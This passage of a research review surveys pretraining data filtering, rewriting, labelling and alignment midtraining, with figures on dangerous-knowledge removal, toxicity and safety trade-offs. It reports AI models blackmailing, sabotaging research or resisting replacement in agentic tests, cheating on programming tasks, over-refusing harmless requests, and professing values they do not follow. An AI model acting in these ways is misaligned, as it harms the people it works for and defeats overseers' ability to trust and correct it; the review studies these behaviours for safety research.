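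The curve covers only a small part of the possible mixtures, because a threshold either keeps or removes a whole bin. The threshold also changes the balance between the original sources as a side effect. For example, suppose scientific papers make up 4% of a corpus and a filter for dangerous biology deletes 5% of the corpus, half of it from those papers. Their share falls to about 1.6% unless the developer restores it.

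### Early filtering experiments

In 2021, Ngo and colleagues found that filtering made their model less harmful but slightly worse at modelling language. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues compared several training objectives by their trade-off curves. Comparing curves is fairer than comparing single models, because a stricter setting alone can make one method look safer than another.

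Conditional training, an early form of labelling, was one alternative to filtering. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at around 100 million parameters, conditional training produced less toxic models than fine-tuning did.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering out toxic documents made models generate less toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the filtered models were also worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. Filtering therefore reduced capability. It also improved one safety outcome while worsening another, because models that are worse at identifying toxicity are less useful for content moderation.

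### Removing knowledge about weapons

Later experiments removed much narrower material. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at the AI company Anthropic to filter out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so both datasets had the same number of documents.

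They tested harmful knowledge with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark about subjects relevant to weapons. With four options, guessing scores 25%. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction, because they measure what remains above guessing:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The unfiltered model showed little knowledge to begin with, so the large relative reduction amounts to only 2.9 points. Each accuracy has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the relative reduction has a standard error of about 5 or 6 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

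At the same threshold, scores on MMLU, code, prose and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. Changing the threshold changed how much harmful knowledge and capability the model kept. When filtering was too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the deleted text. Mathematics scores fell at some thresholds and rose at others. These swings are probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why deleting text about weapons would improve mathematics. The researchers chose 0.939 from the thresholds they tried, so part of its good result may also be luck.

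The choice of classifier mattered as much as the threshold. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate on artificial test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are really harmful. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when Chen, Tucker and colleagues used both in a two-step filter, harmful knowledge rose slightly, and the small model worked better alone. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. If so, a classifier's test accuracy is a poor predictor of the trade-off curve it will give.

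#### Filtering about a twelfth of the documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered far more text and tested the resulting models more severely. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in midtraining, and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon.

A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. The stronger filter deleted any document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weaker filter treated pretraining in the same way, but in midtraining a second classifier rechecked the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless, so the filter deleted 4.96% of midtraining documents. The researchers replaced the deleted documents with flagged ones that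 the second classifier had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text similar. Running the second classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

In Deep Ignorance, the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology part of WMDP, which left much more knowledge to remove than in the Anthropic experiment. The paper also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. It therefore added two stricter tests. One drops the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

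On the test with separately rated answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts internal processing of harmful material. If shortcuts let a model guess some WMDP answers from the options, the 5.8 points left after filtering in the Anthropic result may overstate what the model still knew.

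O'Brien and colleagues measured general capability on 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, leaving out biology and related medicine, and on three tests of common sense and reading comprehension. They found no apparent overall loss outside biology. Tice and colleagues filtered out a similar share of documents to remove discussion of AI, and their benchmark average fell by about one point.

The filter was deliberately crude and deleted many harmless documents. The model trained on the remaining text for slightly more than one pass to make up the missing tokens. Removing a twelfth of the documents had no visible effect on general benchmarks, so a more precise filter should lower scores even less.

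The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models resisted relearning it better than models with post-training safeguards did. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, quickly lost its effect even when the fine-tuning text was harmless. However, when the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore offers little protection in a system that can search for the missing information.

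They also mixed false documents about dangerous biology into the midtraining data for the same purpose. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the models still learned enough about the subject from the false documents to guess better.

### Varying the share of toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues instead added toxic text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. The toxic share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, with two runs at each step. Because they kept the amount of clean text constant, the total training data grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Those totals imply a toxic share of about 22% at the top setting, not 25%.

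The more 4chan text a model had seen, the more toxic its own writing was, but the better it detected toxicity. The researchers then tried to make each model less toxic with inference-time intervention. This method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, and steers the activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then increased again. The best share therefore depended on whether the developer would steer the model after pretraining, since 0% was best without steering.

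Their explanation concerns overlap between concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts cannot all be perpendicular. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. If toxicity overlaps strongly with, say, informal speech, steering away from toxicity also damages informal speech. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve concepts, giving a rare concept more training data reduced its entanglement to about the level of the others.

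The evidence from the real models is weaker. On average, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity detected toxicity only about one percentage point better in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the model trained on none. The researchers argue that the few best components matter more than the average, because steering acts only on those components.

A moderate amount of toxic text also raised MMLU scores, which they attribute to greater variety of language, but extra training could also be the cause. If 4chan posts were as useful as web text, then by the loss law from the earlier calculations, going from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens would lower the loss by 0.03 to 0.04 nats, more than fifty times the effect of displacing 1% of a 500-billion-token budget. A control with extra C4 in place of 4chan would distinguish between the two explanations. MMLU is also a doubtful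 measure for such small models, since the larger models that Maini and colleagues trained on about thirty times as many tokens scored only 27% to 29%.

The 4chan experiment's steps of 5 percentage points are too coarse for many practical decisions. In the corpus used by Minder and colleagues, 5.5% of the tokens were in documents that a classifier rated as harmful. Maini and colleagues built that classifier to cover more than toxic text, including risky medical or financial advice, mentions of crime and adult themes. Toxic text alone may therefore make up less than 5% of a typical corpus, which would put it between the experiment's two lowest settings, 0% and 5%.

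### Why narrow knowledge and toxic text give different trade-offs

Developers filter out weapons knowledge to keep the model ignorant of it. Ignorance helps much less with toxicity, because the model should still recognise abuse, refuse to write it and discuss it with people who have suffered it. The model would learn to do these things from examples in toxic text, so part of the text that the filter removes is useful for safety.

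The two kinds of text are also spread differently through a corpus. Technical knowledge about weapons appears mainly in a few specialised documents, and most tasks never require it. Toxicity is a way of speaking that can appear in any conversation, alongside slang, jokes, political argument and the dialects of minority groups. A toxicity filter therefore deletes a wider range of material for each unit of harm it prevents, so the ratio $a/b$ on its trade-off curve starts higher and probably rises sooner.

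Even narrow knowledge is hard to separate if the model can work it out from harmless text. *Beyond Safe Data* tests this in the artificial environment of invented medical facts mentioned earlier. Forward facts go from a drug to its effect, and reverse facts go from an effect to a drug that causes it. Only reverse facts about dangerous effects count as harmful, because they show how to hurt someone. Forward facts about the same drugs count as ordinary safety information.

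The experimenters trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens. After they deleted every harmful fact, attackers who supplied the opening of the answer still got the harmful answer 30.6% of the time. After harmless fine-tuning, the rate was 43.2%. The models had evidently learned to reverse the forward facts. Also deleting the forward facts about dangerous effects brought both rates close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

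In this example, the model loses much more capability once the filter starts removing harmless text that supports the harmful knowledge. Ordinary chemistry and biology similarly support knowledge of weapons. The results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that much dangerous biology consists of specific facts that a model with 6.9 billion parameters cannot derive from general science. A much more capable model might derive more of them, which would make the same filter less effective.

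### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues kept the subject matter of harmful documents but changed its presentation. They trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, mostly on educational web pages, with programming, mathematics and synthetic textbook-style text. They scored each web document from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), using the higher of two classifiers' scores because they preferred flagging harmless text to missing harmful text. One small model they tested wrongly gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for "illegal activity".

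A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 into formats such as podcasts, lessons and conversations between a parent and child. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history and why it was cruel. The researchers used documents scored 4 or 5 to make dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and another politely refuses and explains why. They then turned those dialogues into moral education texts written like articles on an educational website.

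The rewritten documents came to about 100 billion tokens, and the researchers elsewhere describe a synthetic dataset of 300 billion. locuslab's model card, *safelm 1.7b*, lists a training run of 600 billion tokens. If the run used each collection once in full, the rewritten documents would make up a sixth of it and the synthetic dataset half, compared with about 1% in the main experiment of Tice and colleagues. A collection's size is only a rough guide to its mixture weight, because a developer can use part of it or repeat it.

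The table compares models trained on four versions of the data. The attack success rate is measured after post-training and a further round of harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Raw text | Score 0 only | With rewritten text | With refusals and moral education too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 38.8 | 43.8 | 33.6 | 20.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 45.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
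| ARC Easy | 76.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.8 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| PIQA | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| TriviaQA | 35.2 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| WinoGrande | 57.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
| MMLU | 27.4 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Benchmark average | 42.8 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |

Training only on the safest text made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This agrees with the 4chan experiment, although chance could account for much of a 5-point difference.

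Adding rewritten text to the safest text lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points. Adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points, to 25.1%, and adding moral education lowered it by another 5.1. By the researchers' own figures, moral education brought the smallest of the three gains, although they say it brought the largest. It might have lowered the rate more if they had added it first. Each step also increased the amount of synthetic text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of moral explanation from the effect of more safety text of any kind.

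Immediately after post-training, all the models had attack success rates near zero, including the one trained on raw text. The pretraining data affected how well this resistance survived further fine-tuning. For a developer who controls the model and never fine-tunes it again, the benefit could be much smaller than the table suggests.

The benchmark average barely changes, but some of the tests could not have shown a loss. All the models scored close to chance on CommonsenseQA (20%) and MMLU (25%). GSM8K scores were also very low, though they fell from 7.7% to 4.7% when refusals and moral education were added to the rewritten text. Without these three tests, the model trained on raw text averages 55.3% and the one trained with all the safety text averages 55.4%, so the finding of no overall loss does not depend on them.

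Scores on TriviaQA, which measures factual recall, fell by about 2 points once the data included rewritten text. Rewriting may have dropped some facts, which the researchers saw happen with early versions of their instructions. They warn that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual coverage, but their model trained that way lost just 0.6 points on TriviaQA and 0.1 on average. The problem with filtering in this experiment was its effect on safety rather than capability.

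### Does SafeLM refuse too much?

Maini and colleagues tested over-refusal on 300 harmless requests that sounded controversial. They compared the safety-pretrained models with a conventionally trained one and concluded that safety pretraining did not reduce helpfulness or increase over-refusal. In their introduction, however, they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

Two other groups later found substantial over-refusal. Minder and colleagues reported that SafeLM refused 33.2% of benign prompts, about twice the rate of their own models. In *Beyond Safe Data*, SafeLM gave helpful answers to 88.7% of 300 everyday requests, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. It refused to help advertise a nappy, and it refused to write an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style on the ground that the style was culturally inappropriate. It also scored 13.1% on IFEval, the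 instruction-following test, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary model.

These results need not contradict the original claim, because Maini and colleagues compared models with nearly the same post-training, whereas the other groups compared SafeLM with models that had different post-training. When Minder and colleagues gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training, its refusals of benign prompts fell to 17.3%, almost the same as for their own models, but its attack success rate rose.

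Much of the over-refusal therefore came from post-training, as did some of the resistance to attacks. The 33.2% figure fairly describes the finished SafeLM, but it is poor evidence that rewritten text and refusals in pretraining make a model refuse too much. A more direct test would give the raw-text model the same post-training as SafeLM and compare the two on the prompts that Minder and colleagues used.

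### Labelling harmful text

SafeLM's full recipe also used labels. In documents rated unsafe, Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random positions amounting to 5% of the document's length. When the model generates text, a modified search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce the marker. With labels, the attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they used the marker only in post-training. Marking 3% or 10% of positions worked less well than 5%. The search procedure also adds computation to every answer, which pretraining benchmarks don't measure.

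The spacing of the safety judgements in the labelling method of *Beyond Safe Data* can also be adjusted. In models with 360 million parameters, attackers who supplied the opening of the answer got unsafe compliance 21% of the time when labelled segments were limited to 100 words, 27% at 200 words, 39% at 300 and 33% at 1,000. Assuming five tokens per label and about 1.3 tokens per word, labels would be about 4% of the text at 100 words and 0.4% at 1,000. The most closely spaced labels were the most effective, but unsafe compliance did not rise steadily with segment length. The comparison did not include capability, so it cannot show where the best trade-off lies.

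The main model, with 1.7 billion parameters, lost little capability, if any. It averaged 46.8% on six knowledge and common-sense tests, compared with 47.6% for the control, but scored slightly higher than the control on IFEval. Labels displace some training tokens, but the loss law predicts that this has only a tiny effect, so it probably doesn't explain the 0.8-point difference, if that difference is real.

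Labels in pretraining made the base model safer. When the experimenters gave it the beginnings of harmful texts to complete, the attack success rate was 2.9%, compared with 9.9% for the control. But this benefit disappeared after post-training without labels. Attackers who supplied the opening of the answer then succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 64% against a model that had never seen labels. With labels only in post-training the rate was 18%, and with labels in both stages it was 7%. Testing only the base model would therefore not have shown how much the benefit depends on using labels in post-training too.

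In the artificial medical environment, the experimenters directly compared labelling with filtering and rewriting. After rewriting, the model gave the harmful answer 43.0% of the time under the first attack and 62.0% after harmless fine-tuning, both higher than with filtering. Deleting the harmful facts and labelling the rest reduced the rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on safe questions. This is the clearest case in which one treatment beats another on every measured outcome, but the environment is artificial and the rewriting used a fixed template, whereas SafeLM used varied documents.

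Labels are less suitable for dangerous knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues argue that a model still learns the harmful material during conditional training, so an attacker might extract it. *Beyond Safe Data* supports this concern. Attack success rose from 7% to 79.5% when attackers fine-tuned the labelled model on harmful examples and the developer had no control over the process. Developers who publish a model's parameters have no such control, so filtering offers them more lasting protection against the misuse of specific facts.

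### What each design can show about mixture weights

The two studies of weapons knowledge held the amount of training text fixed, so they measured the net effect of replacing flagged text with other text. This is the comparison a developer with a fixed budget needs. But changing the filtering threshold changes both how much text is deleted and what kind. If the model loses more capability at a low threshold, the cause could be that more text was deleted or that the additional documents were more useful.

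The 4chan experiment avoids this problem because its toxic text comes from one source at every setting. It is the closest of these studies to a true experiment on mixture weights, but the total amount of training rises with the toxic share. The SafeLM comparisons change the kind of text and its quantity together, so they can show that one complete recipe is better than another, but not, for example, how much the refusal rate changes with each percentage point of web text.

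A cleaner experiment would fix the classifier and its threshold, keep a random 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the flagged documents, and replace the rest with an equal amount of new ordinary text, so that only the share of flagged text varied. By independently varying the share of alignment text as well, researchers could also see whether removing flagged text and adding alignment text substitute for each other.

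Removing text can also reduce the capability lost by adding other text. O'Brien and colleagues deleted about a twelfth of their pretraining documents and filled the gap partly by repeating text. A developer could use some of that space for alignment-relevant data instead. At a share of 1%, the new data would displace repeated documents rather than fresh ones, so it should raise the loss by no more than the already small amount that the loss law predicts for displacing fresh text.

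## Late insertion and what developers report

After pretraining a model, a developer can still add alignment-relevant data in a much shorter stage. This takes far less text than adding it throughout pretraining, and the developer can compare several versions without repeating the main run. A late stage displaces almost no ordinary text, but alignment text can make up half or more of what the model trains on just before post-training. Any safety tax would therefore come mainly from the model forgetting some of what it learned earlier.

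### One set of documents, two very different shares

Suppose a developer mixes 190 million tokens of alignment text with an equal amount of replay. Alignment text then makes up 50% of a stage of 380 million tokens, but it is equal to only 0.003% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining. The stage makes training 0.006% longer. If the developer cut 190 million ordinary tokens from pretraining to compensate, the loss law predicts that the loss would rise by no more than about a millionth of a nat.

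Interference could be much larger with late insertion. If the developer spreads the alignment documents evenly over pretraining, the model sees a lot of ordinary text after almost all of them and can relearn anything they disrupted. In a short final stage, alignment text makes up half of every batch, and no further pretraining follows.

Replay limits the damage. Let $g$ and $h$ again be the gradients for general text and alignment text. If replay makes up a share $\rho$ of each batch, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the general loss by approximately

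$$\Delta J \approx -\eta \left[ \rho \lVert g \rVert^2 + (1-\rho)\, g \cdot h \right]$$

Even when the two kinds of text conflict ($g \cdot h < 0$), the general loss falls as long as $\rho \lVert g \rVert^2$ exceeds $-(1-\rho)\, g \cdot h$. At the end of pretraining $g$ is usually small, because the model has already learned most of what it can from general text, so replay offers little protection at first. As the alignment text moves the model away from that state, $g$ grows and replay pulls the model back. Without replay ($\rho = 0$), nothing in the stage opposes the drift.

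### Starting partway through pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate starting points. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data consisted of the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education texts that Maini and colleagues had made. One model received this data from the beginning, another after 20% of training and a third after 60%. The second and third trained only on text rated safe until then, and a fourth trained on safe text throughout. They ran the comparison with and without the markers that flag harmful text.

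With ordinary decoding, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the hardest to get harmful text from, and the model trained only on safe text was the easiest. Starting in the middle of training also gave the safest models after instruction tuning. Timing mattered most after a further round of harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, where starting at about 20% worked best. The search procedure that steers away from the harm marker, however, worked best when the markers had been present from the start, probably because the model had more training at predicting them.

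Sam and colleagues suggest that a model develops more robust safety behaviour if it first learns language and general knowledge. They did not test this explanation, and the quantity of safety data changed along with the timing. The three models trained on mixtures containing safety data for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens. The researchers point out that safety did not rise steadily with quantity, so quantity alone cannot explain the results in any simple way. But the same pattern would appear if an intermediate quantity were best. A run that introduced safety data 20% of the way through training, but used no more of it than the run that introduced it at 60%, would help to separate the effects of timing and quantity.

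Over-refusal changed little. Models that received safety data early refused everyday requests slightly less often with ordinary decoding and slightly more often with the marker-avoiding search, though their answers under that search were more often helpful.

Capability did not suffer from an early start. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is calculated from the published scores.

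| Start of safety data | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 41.2 |
| 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 40.5 |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1 | 6.0 | 41.1 |

Sam and colleagues interpret these results as a mild benefit from early safety data, which they attribute to the data's quality as training text. Nearly all of the benefit comes from TriviaQA. Without it, the model with the most safety data leads the model with none by only 0.2 points. The TriviaQA gain may not be real, because Maini and colleagues got a conflicting result with the same model size and much the same data. Their model with all the safety text scored 1.3 points lower on that test than their model trained only on safe text.

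*Mix Early, Forget Less* (2026) gives another reason to start early. Developers often add data for a particular subject or skill only after pretraining. When this data instead made up a few percent of the pretraining mixture, models later learned new material while losing less of the old. This held for specialised subjects and for instruction tuning. Replay during later training helped further, as did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

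If alignment text behaves in the same way, a developer can make its effects more durable by using more of it. Two percent of 5.9 trillion tokens is 118 billion, about 620 times the 190 million in the example above. Under the loss law, displacing that much text would raise the loss by only 0.0003 to 0.0006 nats, and at the price Tice and colleagues paid, generating it would cost about $59,000. Keeping that much text varied could be harder than paying for it. Alignment text may also behave differently from text about a subject, and experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether starting early helps.

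### Midtraining on documents about good behaviour

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to repeat the late-insertion results of Tice and colleagues in conditions closer to those of a commercial model. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and trained it on 230,000 of the same scenario documents, about 340 million tokens. They used no replay, so the stage consisted entirely of alignment text. A second copy received documents in which the AI system misbehaves, and a third skipped the stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

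On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. The effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents. In conversation, both midtrained models behaved at least as well as the model that had skipped midtraining, and on most tests the two were about equal. When the models acted as agents, for instance on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

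The conversation results suggest that the subject of the documents mattered more than how the AI systems in them behaved. OpenAI similarly suggests that training on documents about alignment makes the topic more salient to the model. A fourth model, trained on the same quantity of documents about another subject, would help test whether the subject mattered at all.

The three models also did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on competitive programming problems. This is reassuring because training without replay is the condition most likely to cause forgetting. However, the reinforcement learning trained much the same skills that these tests measure, so it could have reversed an earlier loss. It was less likely to reverse any loss in factual recall or writing, which neither test measures.

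Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic obtained much better safety results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they trained the company's models on documents about its "constitution", a statement of the character and values it wants them to have, and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. Their main tests put a model in charge of a task and give it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Just 14 million tokens of stories lowered the misalignment rate significantly, although they were not about such situations. A larger collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

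The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small model the same reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, and the versions that had already trained on the documents stayed ahead throughout. The company has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The main text of the post doesn't report a replay ratio or capability benchmark scores, so it supports a claim about safety but not about the safety tax.

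In the same post, 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma worked as well as about 85 million tokens of conversations modelled closely on the tests. They also did better on a broader assessment of alignment. A developer who can get much of the safety from 3 million tokens of fine-tuning data has less need to change the pretraining mixture. However, Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents, conversations and reinforcement learning add up.

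In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a model spec, which is a developer's written description of how a model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed the spec. In the tests, which were again agentic, the model learned that the company planned to replace it. The misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion parameters and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning but without the document training lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

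In a further experiment, Li and colleagues fixed the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. The midtrained models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a similar misalignment rate. Even without the documents, though, one of the models became almost perfectly aligned on the test when given enough conversations that included reasoning. The advantage of midtraining was therefore greatest where fine-tuning data was scarce. The post reports no capability scores or replay ratio.

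The effect of the smallest of these interventions faded soonest. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents, roughly 5 million tokens, that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. They describe no replay. The model scored 76.8% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The comparison gives the documents an advantage, because they contained about 27 times as many tokens that the model had to predict.

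After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction tuning, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. The animal documents also raised compassion towards people, compared with documents of the same kind about urban density, and this effect survived instruction tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found no significant change in power-seeking, resistance to jailbreaks or HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. A single capability benchmark gives little evidence about forgetting in other subjects.

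*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses midtraining to influence what a model learns from later harmful fine-tuning, and it reports a wider set of tests. On most of eight benchmarks, including difficult science questions, competition mathematics and factual recall, scores stayed within a narrow band across all treatments and baselines. The researchers conclude that a catastrophic loss of capability does not explain their safety results. A smaller loss remains possible, but they were not trying to measure one.

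### A conflict in 2% of the fine-tuning examples

In most of these studies, later training either supported the documents or was largely unrelated to them. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when some of the later training contradicts the documents. The study used models of 12, 27 and about 110 billion parameters and between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of midtraining, always with equal amounts of documents and replay.

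The main experiment takes place in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly, and another describes dispatchers who always hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a control model on the same total quantity of text, all of it ordinary. After general instruction tuning, each model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so both rules fit the examples. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the two rules called for different crews.

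With 190 million tokens of charter documents, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples to favour the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. The paper gives the size of these conflicting examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, but by either count the charter documents were thousands of times larger. With the conflicting examples included, increasing the charter documents to 1 billion tokens raised the rate only from 13% to 17%.

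The control model also changed, so the effect of the documents is the difference between the two models. The table shows how often the largest model followed the charter.

| Examples used to teach the task | With charter documents | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 53 points |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 15 points |
| 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% | 5% | 8 points |
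| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 0 points |

The documents helped most when the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous. A few clear examples for or against the charter removed most of the documents' effect, and a full set made them redundant. The 27-billion-parameter model showed no benefit from the documents after fine-tuning on conflicting examples, following the charter 5% of the time compared with 10% for its control.

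The model that had learned to pick the cheapest crew could still recite the charter, and it endorsed following rules over making a profit about as often as the model that obeyed the charter. A developer who checked only what the model said about its values would greatly overestimate what the midtraining had achieved.

The documents helped only partly with rules that the fine-tuning examples did not cover. When those examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter one. The gain was smaller when the documents only described those two clauses instead of showing dispatchers applying them. This limitation is serious because developers hope midtraining will cover situations for which they cannot write demonstrations.

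Baines and colleagues measured capability in the largest model, after 190 million tokens of midtraining and ambiguous fine-tuning. MMLU scores and the model's ability to predict web text barely changed. Instruction-following scores fell slightly after both the charter documents and the profit documents. These carry opposite messages, so the message probably did not cause the drop. The midtrained models also refused somewhat more harmless requests. Most of the results come from a single run, so chance could account for these small changes.

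### What a fragile benefit is worth

A safety tax is worth paying only for the safety that remains in the finished model. Suppose midtraining costs $c$ points of capability and improves behaviour by $b$ points compared with an identical model that skipped it. In the weighted sum used earlier, where $\lambda$ is the capability a developer would give up for one point of better behaviour, the midtraining is worthwhile when

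$$\lambda > \frac{c}{b}$$

If the trade lowered capability by half a point (an invented figure), the developer should accept it for the 53-point benefit in the table when $\lambda$ is above 0.009. For the 8-point benefit left after the conflicting examples, $\lambda$ must be above 0.06, almost seven times as high. If there is no benefit, no value of $\lambda$ justifies any loss of capability.

Developers don't know in advance whether their post-training data contains such conflicts. If they think the probability is $p$, the expected benefit is $53(1-p) + 8p$, which is 30.5 points at even odds. A mixture can therefore be on the Pareto frontier immediately after midtraining but dominated once post-training is complete. Finding and correcting 164 bad examples may do more for safety than generating another 800 million tokens of documents.

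A midtrained model can become much less safe even when midtraining still helps almost as much as before. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' experiment but replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with ones that violated the spec. When 2% of the answers were bad, one midtrained model's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31%, while the rate without midtraining rose from 44% to 65%. The benefit of the documents therefore fell only from 38 percentage points to 34. On this evidence, including the documents would still be worth almost as large a loss of capability as before. In the dispatcher experiment, it would be worth a much smaller loss.

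The type of post-training probably explains part of the disagreement about persistence. Kutasov and colleagues trained on their documents and then used reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which rewards much the same behaviour. OpenAI used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and the effect disappeared on unfamiliar tests. Baines and colleagues likewise found that midtraining had much less influence when they taught the dispatching task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, even though the training examples still favoured neither rule.

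Agreement with later training can't fully explain whether documents keep their effect. Tice and colleagues' documents kept their effect through harmless fine-tuning on unrelated subjects, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh's lost most of theirs. Tice and colleagues used at least 100 times as many tokens and tested their models on situations much like those in the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training mattered, because in this comparison they started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned.

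It is not known whether text from early in pretraining would withstand the 2% conflict better. Sam and colleagues' results and *Mix Early, Forget Less* suggest that it might, but neither study used fine-tuning examples that deliberately contradicted a value the model had learned. If early text did prove more durable, a developer could reasonably accept a larger loss of capability for it than for late text with the same immediate effect.

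### Proportions in developers' own reports

The midtraining studies used very little text compared with a large pretraining run. The last column of the table shows what share of 5.9 trillion tokens each amount would be.

| Study | Alignment tokens | Replay | Share of 5.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5 million | None described | 0.0001% |
| Kutasov and colleagues, first set of stories | 14 million | Not stated | 0.0002% |
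| Li and colleagues, scaling test | 41 million | Not stated | 0.0007% |
| Baines and colleagues, main test | 190 million | Equal amount | 0.003% |
| OpenAI | 340 million | None | 0.006% |
| Baines and colleagues, largest test | 1 billion | Equal amount | 0.02% |

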